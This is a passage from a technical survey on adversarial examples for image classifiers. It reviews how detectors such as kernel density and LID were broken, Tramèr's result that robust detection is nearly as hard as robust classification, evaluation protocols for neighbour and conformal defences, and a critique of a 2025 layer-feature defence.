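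### Ten detectors that failed

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and defeated all of them. They first ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the network alone, as an attacker unaware of the detector would. Six of the ten detectors did much worse against this attack than their designers had believed. They then wrote a separate loss function for each remaining detector, so that the altered image would fool both the network and the detector.

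The table shows some of the results. The last two columns give the mean l2 change that a successful attack needed:

| Detector | Data | Attacks detected when the attacker ignores the detector | White-box attack on network and detector | Attack on network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.26 | 2.05 |
| Separate detection network | MNIST | 98% | 2.31 | 2.05 |
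| Detection network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.227 | 0.169 |
| Disagreement under random dropout | MNIST | 75% | 3.68 | 2.05 |
| Disagreement under random dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% | 1.1 | about 0.2 |

The detector on inner layers caught 99% of examples made with FGSM and another early attack. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, it caught 81% and flagged 28% of clean images. Testing it only with the weaker attacks would have made it look close to perfect.

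Even an adaptive attack can make a defence look stronger than it is, as happened with the dropout detector. This detector runs the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off, and flags an image if the outputs disagree. Carlini and Wagner first combined the network and the detector into a single function and attacked that. The detector still caught 60% of the images, because the parts of the loss function had such different scales that gradient descent could not balance them. They then used a loss that favoured images to which many fixed copies of the network, each with its own units switched off, gave the same wrong label. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

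The detector closest to a neighbour vote used kernel density. It takes the label t that the network gives to an image, and compares the image's last-layer features with those of every training example labelled t. Its score is the average of

exp(−D²/σ²),

where D is the distance between the two sets of features and σ is a constant. Nearby examples dominate the average, and the detector flags the image if the average is low. Carlini and Wagner describe it as in effect a k-nearest-neighbour classifier on a network's features.

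On MNIST, this detector raised the mean change to an image from 2.05 to 3.81, the largest in those white-box MNIST tests. People could begin to notice changes of that size. On CIFAR-10, the detector was useless even against an attacker who ignored it, because 80% of adversarial examples had a higher density than the original image. Good results on MNIST are therefore weak evidence that a defence works on photographs, and most white-box tests of DkNN used MNIST.

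Keeping the training data secret did not help either. The attack used a random sample of only 100 training examples. When the attacker had 5% of the data and the defender used the other 95%, the attack succeeded with changes of the same size.

### A detector based on distances to neighbours

Ma and co-authors (2018) proposed a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), an estimate of how many dimensions the data fill around an input. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours among a batch of clean examples, the estimate is

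LID = −1 / (average of log(rᵢ/r_k)).

The estimate of local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is 3.3 for neighbours at distances of 5, 8 and 10, and 19 for neighbours at distances of 9, 9.5 and 10. A high value means the neighbours are all about equally far away, as they would be for a point in empty space between clusters. Ma and co-authors found higher values for adversarial examples than for clean images, and trained a simple classifier to separate the two using the LID at every layer.

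They also tried an adaptive attack, which added a penalty for high LID to the Carlini-Wagner loss. It never succeeded, even with no limit on the size of the change. Athalye and colleagues took this as a sign that the attack was broken, because an unlimited attack should defeat any classifier. The attack's gradient followed the distances to the image's current neighbours, but those neighbours changed as the image moved.

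Athalye and colleagues defeated the detector by attacking only the network, without using the neighbours. They kept altering each image after its label changed, until the wrong label scored far higher than the others. With an l-infinity budget of 0.015 on CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy fell to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of the altered images, compared with 98% of clean ones.

The high LID that Ma and co-authors measured may therefore have been a by-product of attacks that stop as soon as the label changes. Papernot and McDaniel's Carlini-Wagner test of DkNN also used such an attack. However, Ma and co-authors told Athalye and colleagues that they had intended LID as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence.

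Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack is failing for reasons unrelated to robustness:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack with less knowledge does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the change succeeds on fewer than 100% of images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

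The second sign appeared twice in early tests of neighbour defences. Plain BIM was more effective against DkNN than the guide-image attack was, and a label-only attack on 1-NN usually beat the white-box attack that worked through a kernel substitute.

### Is rejecting an input easier than labelling it?

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that a detector robust to perturbations of a given size can be turned into a classifier robust to perturbations half that size. Researchers had turned to detection partly because it seemed easier than classifying altered images correctly.

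He defines a detector as a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on a clean image x at budget ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. Rejecting x counts as an error, so a detector that rejects everything is not robust.

Given such a detector, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector. If it accepts the image, return its label.
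2. If it rejects the image, search for any accepted image within ε/2 and return that image's label.
3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to get x′. If the detector rejects x′, the search must find an accepted image, because the detector accepts x and x is within ε/2 of x′. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of x′, and so within ε of x by the triangle inequality. The detector correctly labels every image it accepts within ε of x, so the new classifier is also correct. The argument works for any norm.

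The reverse also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be made into a detector by rejecting any image within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε to x′, and the detector accepts x′. The midpoint is within ε/2 of both x and x′. The classifier gives the midpoint the true label because it is robust at x. It must also give x′ that label, because otherwise the detector would have rejected x′.

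The factor of 2 matches the limit that class separation sets. Without a reject option, no classifier can be robust at ε on two images of different classes that are less than 2ε apart. A classifier with a reject option can reject the images in between, so the two need only be more than ε apart.

Neither construction is practical for a neural network, because both require an exhaustive search around the image. They can still be used to check published claims, by comparing the accuracy claimed for a detector at ε with the best known robust accuracy of any classifier at ε/2. If a paper gives only error rates, Tramèr subtracts the false alarms, the missed attacks and the ordinary classification errors from 100%. For a detector with rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, the claimed accuracy is at least 56%.

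He applied this check to 14 detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. The table includes results for detectors by Ma, Raghuram, Miller, Lee, Roth and their co-authors:

| Detector | Data | Budget | Claimed accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma (LID) | MNIST | l2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram | MNIST | l2, 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
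| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | l2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | l2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Lee | CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

The second row cannot be right as a worst-case claim. A budget of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another class, so the attacker can usually submit a real image of another digit, which the detector should accept.

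For the other rows, the theorem implies that either the detector contains an unnoticed breakthrough in classification or the claim is wrong. Tramèr doubts that exhaustive search would make a classifier far more robust than any practical one, though it might in principle. Adversarially trained networks already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, which suggests that they lack data rather than computing power, and his construction uses no extra data. This is an argument from experience, not a proof, but most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, which makes it much more likely that the claims are wrong. Attacks had already broken several of them.

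Results for certified detectors fit the theory well. The best certified detector Tramèr considered had 37% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the best certified classifier had 39% at 4/255.

The theorem also helps interpret the most favourable result for DkNN. Sitawarin and Wagner needed a mean l2 change of 4.03 to get a wrong label with a credibility of 1. If a filter accepted only images with that credibility, and 4.03 were the true average radius, the theorem would turn this system into a classifier with an average radius of at least 2.0 on the clean images it accepts. In the same experiments, fooling an adversarially trained network without neighbours took a mean change of 2.83. The DkNN result is therefore plausible, but it does not suggest that credibility offers more protection than adversarial training.

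### A protocol for neighbour defences

These cases, together with the surrogate attacks on DkNN, suggest the following procedure:

1. Choose k, the layers and the rejection threshold on clean data before making any adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting at least the detection rate at 1% false alarms, so that readers can compare detectors.
2. Count an attack as successful only if the system accepts the altered image and gives it a wrong label. Count a rejected clean image as an error of the system.
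3. Check every altered image against an exact neighbour search as well as the search the system uses. DkNN finds its neighbours with a hashing method that can miss some of them. If a defence looks much more robust with approximate search, the missed neighbours may be obstructing the attack without removing the adversarial examples.
4. Recompute the guide samples and the distance threshold as the image moves. Sitawarin and Wagner recommend doing so every 10 to 100 steps, and shortening the interval until the results stop improving.
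5. Start from several points, including training images of other classes. Random noise around the original image is not enough to escape every local minimum. A stronger version of the attack aims at each wrong class in turn and keeps the smallest change, which takes nine times as long with ten classes.
6. Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. With a large enough budget, the attacker can replace the image with an accepted image of another class, so an accuracy that levels off above zero means that the attack is failing.
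7. Run the same attack on 1-NN and compare the result with the exact radius, as Sitawarin and Wagner did for both of their attacks.
8. Attack the baseline as hard as the defence. The natural baseline is an adversarially trained network of the same design, tested on the same images, with the same norm and a similar effort to tune the attack.

The seventh step measures the attack's error only for k = 1 on raw pixels. The error may be larger for more neighbours or for network features, where no exact value exists.

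Saving computing time is a poor reason to stop an attack early. Athalye and colleagues ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps of gradient descent. They point out that a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds than if it takes one.

### A protocol for conformal defences

A conformal defence needs different tests, because its output is a set and its promise is an average. The report should state the norm, the budget, the target coverage, the number of calibration examples and, if the method uses noise, the number of noisy copies. The tests themselves are as follows:

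1. Attack the score that the system uses. If it averages the score over random noise, the attack should average its gradient over several noisy copies at each step. Athalye and colleagues did this with ten draws per step against a defence that randomly switches off parts of a network, and reduced its accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 0.031. The designers had tested it with a single gradient step.
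2. Run one attack that pushes the true label's score above the threshold and another, such as OPSA, that enlarges the set.
3. Report coverage and set size together for each attack, along with the shares of sets that are empty, contain one label or contain every label.
4. Include noise without any correction as a baseline. Zargarbashi and colleagues found that prediction sets based on noisy images kept more of their coverage under attack than ordinary sets, even without a raised threshold. A comparison with ordinary conformal prediction alone would credit the certificate with a benefit that comes from the noise.
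5. Draw fresh noise after the attack, as RCP1's guarantee requires.
6. Repeat the test over many random splits into calibration and test data, and use the same splits for every method.

The last step matters because coverage varies between calibration sets even without an attack. For a fixed calibration set, under mild assumptions, it follows a beta distribution with a standard deviation of about

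√(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)).

With a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage across random calibration sets is 1.1 percentage points for 750 calibration points and 2.1 for 200. Measuring coverage on 1,000 test images adds a sampling error of about 0.9 points, so a single run with 750 calibration points has a total standard deviation of about 1.4. A measured coverage of 88% is therefore compatible with a true average of 90%. A one-point difference between two methods in a single run is weak evidence of a real difference.

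If a method comes with a certificate, attacking it also tests the implementation. When average coverage under attack falls clearly below the guaranteed level, the code or the proof contains an error. Coverage well above that level may mean that the certificate is too conservative or that the attack is weak.

### Standard suites and benchmarks

AutoAttack, the usual test suite for classifiers, combines four attacks: two versions of AutoPGD (a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size), FAB and Square Attack. Only Square Attack works without gradients, so the suite depends almost entirely on it when run directly on a neighbour vote. In 2026, Wang still had to run AutoAttack on differentiable substitutes for his prototype defence, so the result depended on how well he chose them.

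Leaderboards have a similar gap. RobustBench ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, but it was designed for deterministic models with usable gradients, so it leaves out neighbour votes and defences that add random noise. Tramèr noted that detectors had no benchmark or long-standing baseline comparable to those for classifiers, and he offered his theorem partly as a substitute.

AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark from 2025, measures whether AI agents can break published defences on their own. An agent can write a new attack for each defence, so a missing gradient won't necessarily stop it. A successful attack would count as much as any other, but an agent's failure would be no better evidence of robustness than a person's.

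### The checklist applied to a layer-feature defence

*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, June 2025) proposes a defence that resembles a neighbour vote but compares images with class averages. For each class and each layer of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the defence stores the average features of the training images. It measures the cosine similarity between a new image's features and these averages at each layer, and adds up the similarities for each class. If the highest total is below 0.6855, it treats the image as adversarial and takes a vote among the closest classes at layers 2, 3 and 4. Otherwise it uses the network's label.

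| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Ordinary training | 92.03% | 4.91% |
| ResNet-20 | Layer features | 82.77% | 44.17% |
| ResNet-20 | Adversarial training | 77.64% | 52.94% |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary training | 92.24% | 4.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Layer features | 80.01% | 46.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 78.48% | 50.74% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks have an inherent robustness that earlier work overlooked. But they tested the defence against only one attack, AutoPGD with 20 steps and an l-infinity budget of 8/255, which targeted the network without the defence. This is a grey-box test, so the 44.17% result measures the defence against an attacker who does not know about it. The adversarially trained network did better, even though AutoPGD attacked it directly and it had no hidden defence to help it.

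The choice of threshold also fails the first step of the protocol. Sun and colleagues chose the value that best separated clean images from adversarial ones, and chose the three layers by their accuracy on the test images, including the adversarial ones. Both choices depend on examples from the attack they then used to evaluate the method, although they write that the method uses no prior information about attacks.

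They report that the detector caught 80.28% of adversarial images on ResNet-20, but give no false-alarm rate. The defence can change a clean image's label only after flagging the image, and it lowered clean accuracy on ResNet-20 by 9.26 points, so its false-alarm rate there must have been at least 9.26%. By the same reasoning, the rate on ResNet-18 must have been at least 12.23%. Both are far above the 1% that Carlini and Wagner suggest for comparisons.

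An adaptive attack looks straightforward because the similarities have ordinary gradients, so the attacker needs no surrogate. The detector tests only whether an image is similar enough to some class, not whether that class matches the network's label. An attacker could therefore keep the features at the tested layers close to the true class and change the label in later layers. To do this, the attacker would add a penalty to the usual loss whenever the highest total falls below 0.6855. Sun and colleagues do not report such an attack, so 44.17% is an upper estimate of robust accuracy at this budget, and the true figure may be much lower.
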